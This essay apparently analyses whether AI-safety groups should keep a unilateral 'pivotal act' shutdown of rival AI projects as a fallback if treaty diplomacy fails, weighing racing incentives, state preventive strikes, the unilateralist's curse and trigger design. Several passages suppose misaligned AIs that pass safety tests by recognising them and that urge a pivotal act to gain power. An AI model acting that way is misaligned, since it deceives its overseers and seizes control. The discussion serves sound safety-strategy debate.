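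In *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, a discussion under Critch's post, Wentworth said that an opponent of unilateral action has to show one of two things. The first is that a unilateral act would be so bad that people should accept a much higher chance of extinction to avoid it. The second is that aiming for a unilateral act wouldn't reduce the chance of extinction much more than aiming for joint action by governments. He expected most opponents to mean the second, and he thought Critch had listed problems without making that case.

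Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act apart from the intentions that lead up to it. He argued that nobody can build a project capable of such an attack without causing fear and panic along the way. Wentworth accepted that the intention would cause problems, but he thought aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after counting how others would react.

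When a group wants to hold both plans, as in the proposed synthesis, the disagreement becomes one about how much the fallback harms the campaign to persuade governments. Suppose, as before, that a negotiated halt is worth 1 and a successful shutdown is worth 0.6. Suppose also that the shutdown works a quarter of the time and that the group always notices failure early enough to try it. If persuasion has a 40% chance without the fallback, the campaign alone is worth 0.40. Adding the fallback helps only if the chance of persuasion stays above about 29%. If officials learn of the fallback and the chance falls to 20%, the two-stage strategy is worth 0.32, and the group would have done better without a fallback.

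Someone as pessimistic as Wentworth would get a different answer. If persuasion has a 1% chance, ruining it completely loses almost nothing, while the fallback adds about 0.15. So Critch's argument is strongest against people who believe in their first plan and much weaker against those who think governments will never act, who are also the most likely to want the fallback.

Wentworth's pessimism about governments rests heavily on a comparison between AI and pathogens. A participant in the thread replied that pathogens threaten individuals more than states, whereas an AI system that could overthrow a government would alarm officials for their own sake. Another reader later pointed out that the United States had already restricted China's access to AI training chips, at considerable cost, and had done nothing on that scale about pathogen research. These points make persuading governments look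 more promising, but they also make a private plan more dangerous to hold, because a government that takes AI seriously enough to sign a treaty will also take seriously a group planning to attack the world's data centres.

### Would it really speed up the race?

One commenter doubted that the intention would have much effect on racing, because developers already had more than enough reasons to race. The economic model of firms racing under a shared risk of catastrophe supports this doubt, since its firms race even when they fully believe in the danger. The commenter also thought that if somebody stopped the existing race, most supporters of a pivotal act would see much less need for one.

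A short post called *Claim* uses a simple game to argue that credible plans for a pivotal act may push developers to race, though its author warned that they had not checked the results carefully. In the game, two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. In one version, whoever builds a friendly AI first can immediately control all other AI development. In the other, the loser's project continues and adds its own risk of catastrophe.

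Here is the game with invented numbers. A catastrophe is worth −100 to each developer, building the first safe AGI is worth 20, and seeing the rival build it is worth 0. Each project that runs to completion has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows the expected result for one developer.

| Who races | The first safe AGI stops the other project | Both projects continue |
|---|---|---|
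| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| This developer only | −4 | −4 |
| The rival only | −20 | −20 |
| Both | −12 | −29.6 |

A developer that trusts its rival to hold back should also hold back, whether both projects would continue or the winner would stop the loser. If it expects the rival to race and both projects would continue, joining in lowers its expected result from −20 to −29.6. But if the winner would stop the loser, joining in raises it from −20 to −12, because a second racer adds no danger and gains a share of the prize. In that case, suspicion alone is enough to start a race that both developers would prefer to avoid.

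But on the same numbers, if both developers are going to race anyway, stopping the loser cuts the total risk of catastrophe from 36% to 20%. The effect of the intention therefore depends on whether anyone is holding back. The leading companies in 2026 were already competing hard, so one more reason to race would probably change little for them. But a government that has not started a crash programme to build AGI might start one after learning that somebody else plans to control the technology permanently.

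Another objection was that a group's attitude before it has AGI hardly matters. On this view, an aligned AGI would talk its owners into a pivotal act if that were best and out of it if it weren't. Rivals can foresee this, so they should fear any group close to AGI, whatever its stated plans. That may be right about the final decision, but it doesn't apply to the years before, when the group is hiring and rivals are deciding how fast to go. The group also can't know that its AGI is aligned well enough to give honest advice.

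One commenter distinguished founding a company to carry out a pivotal act from taking the opportunity if it arises, and suggested a norm that well-meaning people who happen to have a system capable of one should use it. Bad actors would ignore any norm against doing so, and good actors would have no need to race one another, since they should be equally happy for another good group to win. This would avoid the hiring problems, because nobody would build an organisation around the plan. But it requires groups to recognise which of their rivals are good, as did OpenAI's promise to assist a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" competitor.

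### Bensinger's worry about stigma

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, replied under Critch's second post that discouraging people from discussing pivotal acts was itself dangerous. He argued that if many people regard the idea as villainous, even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need such an act should try to reduce the stigma, so that humanity has thought the matter through if the need arises. Bensinger thought most of humanity's hope lay in someone carrying out a pivotal act, and he feared that a group which had never felt able to discuss one would rush into it at the last minute.

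He also separated two meanings of "safer". A group that rules out drastic action becomes less likely to cause a disaster itself, but it doesn't necessarily make a disaster less likely. Similarly, when American regulators blocked Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the chance that a faulty test would hurt anyone, but the lack of testing did much more harm.

In the post that Bensinger was answering, Critch still wanted a large change in humanity's course, but he wanted many institutions to bring it about in pieces. For example, several states and companies might separately design, build and install electromagnetic-pulse devices that shut down equipment running rogue AI. He called this approach a pivotal process and thought it would be safer and easier than one group acting alone, because it wouldn't keep raising alarm about a single group trying to change the whole world.

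Yudkowsky doubted that this was any less frightening. He asked who would run the network of devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said he talked openly about burning all the world's AI chips because he wanted to be frank that such plans are scary, and a vague plan sounds milder than it is.

Another commenter put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2–5%, and thought the stigma on LessWrong was instead against gradual measures, which readers dismissed as unworkable. Bensinger gave pivotal processes about the same chance and proposed a bargain in which each side would publicly treat the other's preferred option as worth evaluating.

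Separating discussion from preparation resolves much of this dispute. The harms Critch describes come mainly from recruiting people for an attack and building the means to carry it out, while the benefits Bensinger describes come mainly from careful analysis, which people outside AI companies can do. Discussion alone still raised some concern for Critch, who had met people who half-joked that an AI company should melt the world's chip factories and feared that outsiders would not know whether to take them seriously.

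### How states would respond

A government that discovered such a plan might attack first. A *preventive attack* is one that a state launches because it expects to be weaker later, unlike a pre-emptive attack, which responds to a strike that seems imminent. The political scientist James Fearon explained the logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising power may sincerely promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is strong. The declining power knows this and may prefer to fight now.

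Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a research group will use its AGI against the country, causing a loss of 100. An attack on the group's computers today would certainly work, with a loss of 20, but next year an attack will be impossible. Waiting has an expected loss of 30, so the government attacks, even though it thinks the group is probably harmless. To prevent this, the group has to bring the government's estimate below 20%.

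Making the fallback conditional does little to reassure a government. If the group says it will act only when diplomacy fails, each setback in the talks brings the trigger closer and gives the government a reason to strike before the group acts. A nine-month lead time makes this worse, because the government has nine months after the decision to discover the preparations and stop them. The group can shorten that period by preparing in advance or hiding its work, but a government that finds hidden preparations will trust the group even less.

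In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers are already in this position with one another. They proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which rivals sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance. Other states would have a reason to intervene because that state could dominate them if it succeeded, or endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear and keeping data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

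The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side can retaliate even after the other's missiles have landed. Under MAIM, however, a state has to act before its rival's project succeeds, because afterwards it may be unable to do anything.

MAIM is therefore a fallback with its own trigger. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI criticised that trigger as unclear and warned that states might notice too late that it had been crossed. A large data centre might be meant for commercial chatbots or for a bid for dominance, and satellite images reveal little about progress in algorithms. A state could respond too late if it waits for proof, but acting on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary product.

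A private group planning a unilateral shutdown would be an unusually clear target under MAIM, because its plan, whether announced or concealed, would be the kind of bid for control that MAIM is supposed to deter. Its host country might also suffer, because foreign governments would find it hard to believe the host had no part in the plan.

### Promising restraint

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if they also believe that stopping will keep them safe. A group that wants rivals to slow down must convince them that it will act if they don't and hold back if they do.

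A promise never to attack others is hard to make credible with AI, because a more capable model increases the temptation to break it and outsiders have already seen AI companies revise their safety commitments. A leading state that wants to keep developing AI without provoking an attack faces the same problem, because its rivals care more about what it will be able to do than about what it says today.

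Schelling's remedy for weak promises was to give up options in a way that others can see. An AI developer could let foreign inspectors monitor its largest training runs, give several governments control of a shutdown switch, or refuse to build the means of attack. Each step makes the developer less frightening by making it less able to act alone. These steps make sense for someone who mainly wants the first plan to work, but someone who expects governments to fail would be giving up the fallback.

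### Should the trigger be public?

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both may prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and knows the other fears the same of him. A group that keeps its trigger secret puts its rivals in this position. They know or suspect that the group could attack, but they don't know what would make it do so and must guess from rumours and jokes.

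A public trigger can reduce this fear. If a group publishes the rewritten trigger described earlier, a single developer with a model that can automate AI research knows that having it will not cause a shutdown before the end of 2029. Governments know that a ratified agreement would protect their industries. The group also binds itself, because people can see if it acts early.

Rivals can use the same information to evade the trigger. A third developer might train its model to do badly on the official test, or keep the model secret. Two governments might ratify a treaty with weak inspections, which would block the shutdown permanently. A hostile state can also learn from the published date how long it has to strike.

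Publishing the trigger also affects a campaign of persuasion, because a group that tells governments it will destroy data centres unless they sign a treaty is now threatening them. Critch counted threats among the forcible methods. Some governments might sign, but others would refuse to reward blackmail or would arrest the people responsible. A public trigger may therefore deter rivals but lose the trust that the first plan needs.

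A secret trigger avoids this only while it stays secret. A group with hundreds of employees will probably lose some who disagree with the plan, and they could reveal the trigger. Its discovery would make the group's later assurances worthless. Outside judges also can't rule on a trigger they have never seen.

The case for publishing the trigger is much stronger when a public authority holds a less drastic fallback. Regulators can announce that they will suspend training if a developer fails an inspection, because they have a recognised right to do so and can lift the suspension. They can publish the rule but keep some test questions secret, which makes the inspection harder to game. A private group with an illegal fallback exposes itself to arrest or attack if it publishes the trigger, but has no way to reassure anyone if it keeps the trigger secret.

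### Does a backup plan weaken the first plan?

So far the harm has come mostly from other people's reactions. A fallback may also lower its owner's effort on the first plan.

In experiments published in 2016 as *How Backup Plans Can Harm Goal Pursuit*, Jihae Shin and Katherine Milkman asked participants to unscramble sentences, with a reward such as a free snack for doing well. The researchers first asked some participants to think of other ways to get free food that day in case they missed the reward. Those participants did worse on the task. The results suggested that making a backup plan made people want the original goal less, which lowered their effort.

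A campaign to persuade governments resembles these tasks in that its success depends partly on effort. Its members may be more willing to skip another discouraging meeting with officials if they believe a shutdown will save the world anyway. But the alternative in the experiments was a pleasant substitute for a small reward, while a unilateral shutdown would be a dangerous last resort. People who dread using it might work harder on persuasion. The participants also worked alone for a short time, whereas a campaign lasts for years and has managers, donors and deadlines.

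Shin suggested that people might put off making a backup plan until they have done all they can for their main goal. That is poor advice for a fallback with a long lead time, which could become unusable before anyone starts preparing it. It is better for campaigners to work only on persuasion while a separate body prepares for failure. Critch's Idea A divides the work this way, since he wanted humanity to have emergency tools but didn't want AGI developers to plan them.

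If separate teams work on diplomacy and the shutdown, people who spend years preparing the shutdown will have careers and reputations that depend on its importance, and they may be too quick to conclude that diplomacy has failed. Neither team should decide when to switch from diplomacy to the shutdown.

#### The comparison with solar geoengineering

Climate researchers have argued about a similar risk for years. The first plan is to cut emissions. The fallback is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Many people worry that even researching this fallback will weaken support for cutting emissions.

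In *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts* (2016), Christine Merk, Gert Pönitzsch and Katrin Rehdanz tested whether knowing about a fallback makes people do less to reduce emissions. More than 650 participants in Germany could spend money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had learned about spraying particles into the atmosphere contributed more than those who had not. One explanation is that the fallback alarmed people and made them take climate change more seriously.

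This is better evidence than an opinion poll because participants gave up real money, but it is still weak evidence about the people whose decisions matter most. An alarmed voter may buy an offset, while an oil company may cite the same technology as a reason to delay regulation.

AI developers have different incentives from polluters. Polluters gain from the belief that geoengineering will work, because it would let them keep polluting. Developers gain nothing from a plan to destroy their hardware, so they have no reason to relax because of it. They are more likely to feel threatened and hide what they are doing. Governments are more like polluters, since they might not sign an expensive treaty if they thought somebody else would deal with the danger. But relying on a private group's attack would be an extraordinary gamble, and most governments would probably try to prevent the attack instead.

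The German result suggests that openly studying a drastic fallback need not weaken public support for the first plan, and could strengthen it if people see the research as a sign of danger. That fits Bensinger's case for discussion. The result doesn't support a group secretly building the means of attack in the same way, because people can't take a plan as a warning if they have never heard of it.

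## The AI-enabled pivotal act as a fallback

The most drastic fallback is for one developer to use its advanced AI to stop every other dangerous AI project. Few people like the idea, but its defenders argue that milder measures would fail.

### The case for keeping the option

Yudkowsky made the argument in 2022, in the long list of reasons to expect disaster that Christiano was answering. It goes roughly like this:

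1. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so the ability to build a catastrophic AI spreads. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the first developer could destroy the world, five others could too.
2. A careful developer doesn't stop the others by holding back, or by building something too weak to be dangerous. A sponge is also very safe, but making one wouldn't prevent a careless company from destroying the world six months later.
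3. Somebody therefore has to do something big enough to stop the others, with an AI powerful enough to do it.
4. No mild act will be enough. Yudkowsky knew of nothing that a safely weak AI could do to stop the next developer, and he saw no reason why such a thing should exist.

His example of burning the world's AI chips was a rough measure of the power required, and he said he didn't advocate it.

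Bensinger expected that once a group works out how to build AGI, an AGI will destroy the world within a few years unless somebody completes a pivotal act or process first. He argued that if humanity rules out such acts in advance, it loses in every case where it turns out to need one. A critic suggested that pessimists like these acts because any gamble looks good to someone who expects to lose. Bensinger answered that he saw a pivotal act as a specific solution to a specific problem, not as a gamble.

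In a two-stage strategy, the developer would use the pivotal act only if governments did not agree to a halt. In that case, it may be the only remaining way to prevent extinction. Planning the act frightens rivals and governments even if the developer never carries it out. But the plan could still be worth having if the act would work when diplomacy fails.

### What Yudkowsky and MIRI want now

In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argued that nobody was on course to align an AI capable of a pivotal act, but he did not offer a plan that a developer could follow. MIRI had begun a largely confidential research programme in 2017, aimed at building a minimal aligned AGI that could perform such an act, but in 2020 it admitted that the programme had largely failed.

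*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains why MIRI then turned to governments. MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent extinction. But after the release of ChatGPT, policymakers had begun to discuss the danger more often and more sensibly, which gave MIRI "a glimmer of hope". In 2023 it therefore set a new goal of raising the chance that major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It kept some technical research but expected to give it a lower priority.

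In 2025 Yudkowsky said he would call his new book, written with MIRI's Nate Soares, a success if it helped bring about an effective treaty shutting AI down. He said anything else would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death", according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*.

MIRI held the same position in 2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) mentions an article MIRI placed in The Hill urging the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt. Later that year, MIRI published a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of international talks on governing AI.

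MIRI's first plan is now a treaty. It has become more hopeful about governments, and it had already lost faith in solving alignment in time, which a pivotal act would require. The new position still fits Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that restraint by all the powerful actors would only buy time unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely across the world. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is meant to achieve much of that halt.

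A ban on superintelligence has more political support than it did in 2022, though far less than a treaty would need. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reported that a British MP had introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence, with support from several parties, and that Senator Sanders and Representative Casar had announced similar legislation in the United States. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban. Politicians risk little by introducing or announcing a bill, but anyone who held a pivotal act in reserve in 2022 because they thought governments would never consider a halt should now be less sure of that.

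### Does the fallback survive the failure of the first plan?

A pivotal act needs an aligned AI. The table shows what that means for a strategy that starts with diplomacy.

| | The developer can align a powerful AI | The developer can't |
|---|---|---|
| Governments agree to a halt | Nobody needs the act | The halt protects everyone while it lasts |
| Governments don't agree | The act might work | The act fails, or causes the catastrophe itself |

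The fallback helps in one of the two cases where diplomacy fails. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of alignment thinks the other case is much more likely.

Coordination and alignment also tend to fail together. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 50% chance of aligning its AI, and that the pivotal act would then work 80% of the time. The fallback looks 40% reliable. But the developer will need it only if coordination has failed, which probably means a race, with less time for testing and more pressure to ignore bad results. If the race cuts the chance of alignment to 20%, the fallback is only 16% reliable when the developer needs it.

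If diplomacy has a 30% chance of success, the developer might think its whole strategy has a 58% chance. The true figure is about 41%, so the fallback adds about 11 percentage points rather than 28.

Pursuing one plan can also draw people away from the other. One commenter on MIRI's strategy update predicted that the organisation would probably fail to gain much political influence, but would succeed in discouraging technical research. If that is right, a campaign for a halt makes the fallback less likely to work.

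The two failures could also be linked in the opposite way. Governments might refuse to sign a treaty because AI systems keep behaving well, and good behaviour is some evidence that alignment is easy. But if alignment is easy, rival developers will probably succeed at it too, so nobody would need to stop them. The act is most valuable when alignment is hard enough that careless developers fail but easy enough that a careful one succeeds during a race. Anyone who defends the act as a fallback has to believe that this range of difficulty is fairly wide.

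#### A longer chain than it looks

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises strategies that work only if every one of a series of conditions holds. It identifies eight such conditions in a simplified version of Google's April 2025 safety plan. If each had an independent 90% chance of holding, all eight would hold 43% of the time. The post argues for plans with alternatives, so that the plan can still succeed if one approach fails.

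An AI-enabled pivotal act can serve as a fallback only if the developer is ahead of its rivals, its AI is aligned, the act works and the effect lasts.

A commenter on Critch's first post thought the last condition was the hardest. The commenter predicted that every government would treat the developer as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild their factories and be more hostile than before. To prevent this, the developer's AI would have to be able to defeat the world's armed forces, or the developer would have to become a kind of world government. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to make safely than one that people could trust with anything. A defender replied that an act need not antagonise governments, but conceded that the available examples weren't very good or realistic. Bensinger also wanted people to look for gentler acts, partly because it might be easier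 to align an AI to carry them out.

#### How sure could the developer be?

The developer also can't rehearse the act. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at something like this, because people would notice. The developer has to rely on tests in which nothing is at stake, and models can recognise some tests.

Suppose an aligned AI passes the developer's tests 95% of the time and a misaligned one passes 30% of the time. If the chance of alignment was 50% before testing, a pass raises it to 76%. If a race had already cut the chance to 20% before testing, a pass raises it to only 44%, so the AI is still probably misaligned.

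Whether 44% is good enough depends on how likely disaster is if the developer does nothing. The estimates here assume that using a misaligned AI always ends in disaster, and that a failed act by an aligned AI leaves the risk unchanged. If the developer puts the chance of disaster without the act at 95%, acting would raise humanity's chance of survival from 5% to about 36%. If it puts that chance at only 30%, acting would lower the chance of survival from 70% to about 41%.

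Yudkowsky's position is close to the first case. He wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thought the alternative was almost certain death. The argument for the act is therefore only as strong as the forecast of doom, and two developers with identical AIs and test results could reach opposite conclusions if their forecasts differed.

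### A short window

Most fallbacks are available from the start and expire later. A pivotal act only becomes available once the developer has an AI that can carry it out, and it expires when a rival has a dangerous AI too. If diplomacy fails five years before the developer has such an AI, the developer can only wait, no matter how quickly it notices the failure.

How long the developer has to judge whether diplomacy has failed depends on its lead over rivals. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) considers a scenario in which the leading AI company has a lead of two to nine months to spend on safety. Suppose the developer needs three months to test its AI and two months to carry out the act. With a nine-month lead, it has four months to judge whether diplomacy has failed. With a five-month lead it has no time, and with a two-month lead a rival catches up before the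 tests are finished. The developer may not know how long its lead is, because its rivals keep their progress secret.

Safeguards shorten the window. Bensinger expected careful projects to be much slower than careless ones even without added safeguards, and he was extremely reluctant to add any step that alignment didn't require. A two-month outside review might prevent a terrible mistake, but it might also let a careless rival finish first.

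The hurry was one reason he wanted people to discuss pivotal acts years beforehand. But they can't know how the tests will turn out, how far behind the rivals will be or what governments will be doing that month.

### Does having the capability prove that diplomacy has failed?

One commenter on Critch's first post thought that being able to carry out a pivotal act would itself be evidence relevant to the decision. A developer that finds it has an AI able to stop all its competitors should conclude that AGI has arrived sooner than many people expected, that progress is fast, and that other developers are probably close behind. It should also conclude that existing regulation isn't good enough, since regulation didn't stop the developer itself from getting this far.

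If this is right, a trigger that depends on regulation failing will fire the day the fallback becomes available. The condition will be met whether the developer should act or wait, so it can't help the developer decide between them. The two-stage strategy then amounts to deciding years in advance to act as soon as possible.

Another commenter replied that a competent reasoner would have reached this view long before the AI was finished. Regulation barely existed, and the developer could see that nobody was stopping it. This weakens the inference a great deal, because a developer that already expected to reach the capability without interference learns little from reaching it. A developer that treats the event as a revelation either wasn't paying attention or wanted a reason to act. The developer could also have told governments what it expected while they had more time to respond.

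The same commenter disputed the inference about speed, arguing that the ability to disrupt other projects might come from a fairly narrow skill. If so, having that ability would be only weak evidence of how close anyone is to a catastrophic AI.

Even a developer that is surprised to reach the capability shouldn't conclude that diplomacy has failed. Suppose it gave diplomacy a 40% chance of success. It expected to reach the capability in 90% of the cases where diplomacy fails, and in 50% of the cases where diplomacy eventually succeeds, since a treaty might come late. Reaching the capability then lowers diplomacy's chance from 40% to 27%.

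The calculation leaves out an effect that favours diplomacy. Showing outsiders an AI that could shut down every competitor would be by far the most startling of the demonstrations Critch wanted developers to give. It would also be dangerous, since officials might try to seize the AI or build their own. But the developer would have its strongest argument for a halt just when, on the first commenter's reasoning, it should give up on persuasion.

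A sensible trigger would therefore not count the developer's own capability as evidence that diplomacy has failed. It should rely on direct evidence about rivals and on events that could turn out either way, such as what governments do after they have seen the AI.

### Who decides?

The commenter who proposed the inference also worried about a developer rushing to act with an AI that might not be aligned. They thought an ordinary cost-benefit calculation could handle this, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get that calculation systematically wrong.

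Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who can each do something that affects everyone. All of them want what is best, and each acts if they judge that the benefits exceed the harm. Some will overestimate the net benefit and others will underestimate it. Only one person needs to act, so the most optimistic person in effect decides for everyone. The same problem applies to teams considering a pivotal act, even if every team is unbiased.

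If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *e* of wrongly concluding that it should act, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ.

With five developers and a 10% chance of error for each, this comes to 41%. A developer might think that its own 10% risk of a mistake was tolerable, but the world would face a risk four times as large. (If the developers all read the same reports and made the same mistakes, the figure would be closer to 10%.)

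Bostrom and colleagues give a real example of the curse. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced wild rabbits, and one landowner did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

They suggest that people pool their information, defer to an existing institution, or vote and accept the result. Someone who can't communicate with the others should ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In their model, the margin a person should require almost doubles when the group grows from two to four.

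A vote reduces false alarms but makes the group slower to recognise a real failure. The next table assumes five independent judges. Each has a 10% chance of declaring failure when diplomacy would have worked and a 70% chance of recognising a real failure.

| Rule | Fires although diplomacy would have worked | Fires when diplomacy has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act | 41% | 99.8% |
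| Three must agree | 0.9% | 84% |
| Four must agree | 0.05% | 53% |

For an irreversible act, either voting rule is far better than letting each developer decide. But four votes are hard to get, and in a short window the judges may not have time to meet again.

It matters who votes, too. A vote among the developers able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the capability because they thought the act was a bad idea. It also leaves out everyone else the act would affect.

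#### Two replies for the defender

Treaties have the same problem in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also applies when any one party can block something that needs everyone's consent. If a halt requires five states and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the halt fails 41% of the time. A developer that waits for unanimous agreement lets the most reluctant government decide.

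Acting alone has also often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* starts from this concession. But Ellsberg gave the public information and left others free to decide what to do about it, whereas a developer that shut down its rivals would take that decision away from them. Cases where acting alone succeeded may also be easier to remember than cases where it failed.

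#### The developer's interests and the AI's advice

The curse applies even to unselfish developers, but a developer in this position would also have a strong selfish motive, because stopping every other project would give it sole control of the most powerful technology in the world. Even sincere people find it easier to believe that a disaster is coming if the remedy would put them in charge. If this bias raised each developer's chance of error from 10% to 20%, the chance that at least one of five acts wrongly would rise to 67%.

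An AGI's owners might naturally ask it whether a pivotal act is needed. Another commenter on Critch's post imagined an aligned AGI telling its owners that it could take complete control immediately, and that a second project, one day behind, had got alignment wrong. The commenter assumed the AGI was aligned, but real owners would have to rely on its claim about the rival without time to check it.

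The developer in the earlier example has an AI with a 44% chance of being aligned after passing its tests. Suppose an aligned AI would recommend the pivotal act only in the 30% of cases where the world needs it, while a misaligned AI would always recommend it because the act would give it enormous power. If the AI recommends the act, the chance that it is aligned falls to 19%, so the developer should trust it less, even though this is the advice the developer most wants to hear.

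An AI's advice against acting would be more reassuring than advice to act, but a misaligned AI might also recommend waiting if delay benefited it, so the developer needs evidence that doesn't come through the AI.

### Fallbacks with fewer of these faults

*Governments could hold the shutdown powers.* They already have some. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* describes how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which forced the company to disable both. This took no superhuman AI, and officials could reverse it. But the order applied to one American company's products, and it didn't affect projects abroad or stop anyone from training a new model.

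States could also hold such powers over each other. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A could destroy computing hardware using kill switches that the rival country would control. These switches don't depend on an AI, so they still work if nobody has solved alignment. Engineers can also install them beforehand, so states don't acquire the power at the last minute. However, the countries must first reach some agreement, so the switches can serve as a fallback if a treaty collapses, but not if there was never a treaty.

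These powers also work only for a limited time. In its memo on the subject, MIRI warns that AI agents will probably soon be self-sufficient enough to operate outside human control. After that, a government's shutdown order might be impossible to carry out.

*Many institutions could share the work.* Critch preferred this "pivotal process" to one company acting alone. He admitted that it takes more coordination and didn't claim that humanity would succeed.

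Yudkowsky objected that Critch's proposal still involved coercion and that Critch had merely left it vague. Besides his questions about monitoring and unwilling countries, he asked who would make sure that the resulting power stayed friendly to its own citizens. Critch didn't answer these questions in his proposal, so the objection stands against it as written.

A process that uses as much force as a single company's act isn't necessarily as bad, if several participants can refuse to go on. If four out of five governments must agree before anyone uses force, one government's mistake isn't enough to start a disaster. But two reluctant governments can also block the process when the world needs it.

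*Planners could adapt to the existing political will.* Greenblatt, whose blog is published by Redwood Research, argues that the right plan depends on how much support AI companies, the US government and China provide.

| Plan | Support | Time or resources for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About ten years |
| B | The US government secures a lead | One to three years |
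| C | The leading company spends its lead on safety | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team inside a company that mostly doesn't care | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost none | Very little, so the priority is to build support |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, and thinks people should concentrate on Plans C and D. His *Plan A* is separate from the AI Futures Project's proposal of the same name.

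If the talks collapse, a developer following Greenblatt's scheme moves from Plan A or B to Plan C and spends its lead on safety research. Unlike in the synthesis, it doesn't attack anyone. If it misjudged the talks, it has lost some time and can go back to supporting them, so the trigger can be much less precise.

The scheme still has the other faults. Plans C and D need alignment to succeed in a race, with months or less to spare. Bensinger could also object that a careful company that uses its lead well still hasn't stopped the next developer. Greenblatt's figures suggest he expects a lot of danger to remain when support is weak, but he would rather reduce that danger than stake everything on one act.

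*Governments could stop before anyone has the capability.* *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* also discusses a survey of four possible futures by two MIRI researchers, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher. They favour "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work and then agree to use it. In the post's interpretation, this future depends on the fewest conditions. Barnett and Scher think the other three carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, including one in which the US government races ahead to take unilateral control of AI worldwide. So by 2025, researchers at MIRI, which coined the term "pivotal act", were warning against something very like one, even with a government in charge.

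A halt needs a way to end. According to a footnote in MIRI's strategy update, Yudkowsky and Soares want humanity to use the time to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people can attempt alignment. Several readers replied that this could take many decades. Under *New report*, one commenter doubted that the AI Futures Project's plan had a better exit than MIRI's treaty, since the treaty at least sets up an international body that can change the rules. A developer that had carried out a pivotal act would face the same problem, with most of the world against it.

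### The best trigger a defender could write

Someone who still wants to keep the act in reserve could improve a great deal on "if AGI research is proliferating without impending shutdown". Here is an attempt. The developer may act only if all of these conditions hold:

1. A named rival is within six months of an AI that would probably cause an irreversible catastrophe. The evidence must come from the rival's project, not from the developer's own progress.
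2. The governments with authority over that rival have seen the evidence, and 60 days have passed without effective action.
3. Outside testers have spent 90 days on the developer's AI and put the chance that it is misaligned below 5%, without relying on anything it says about itself.
4. Four of five outside judges agree that acting is better than waiting. Some come from countries that the act would affect, and neither the developer nor its AI has a vote.

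If any condition is in doubt, the developer doesn't act. It gives what it knows to governments and keeps its AI locked down.

This trigger sets a good standard of evidence because the developer's own capability can't set it off and each condition could turn out to be false. It also gives governments one more chance to respond, with better information than they have ever had.

The fallback passes the test of dependence only because the third condition prevents the developer from carrying it out with an AI that is probably misaligned. In the earlier example, where a race had cut the chance of alignment to 20%, an AI that passed the tests still had a 56% chance of being misaligned, more than ten times the limit. Unless testers find much better methods, the fallback will usually be unavailable when the developer needs it.

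The procedure might also take too long. It would last about five and a half months if the testers work while the governments deliberate, the judges take two weeks and the act takes two months. If the developer's lead is equally likely to be anything from two to nine months, the developer has about an even chance of finishing before a rival catches up. The developer could save time by testing earlier versions of its AI, but the results might not apply to the final one.

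The judges solve much of the problem of the curse, provided the developer obeys them. But nobody outside the company can enforce their ruling, because the developer has an AI that is, by assumption, more powerful than anyone who might object. In 2026, AI companies revised their promises and judged their own compliance when keeping those promises would have required much smaller sacrifices. A developer convinced that extinction was months away would be under far more pressure to ignore a three-to-two vote.

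The defender could fix this by giving the judges physical control, for example with a lock on the AI that only they can open. Governments would then want to appoint the judges and would have a strong claim to do so. At that point, the developer would have handed its fallback to a public body, which is what Critch wanted in Idea A.
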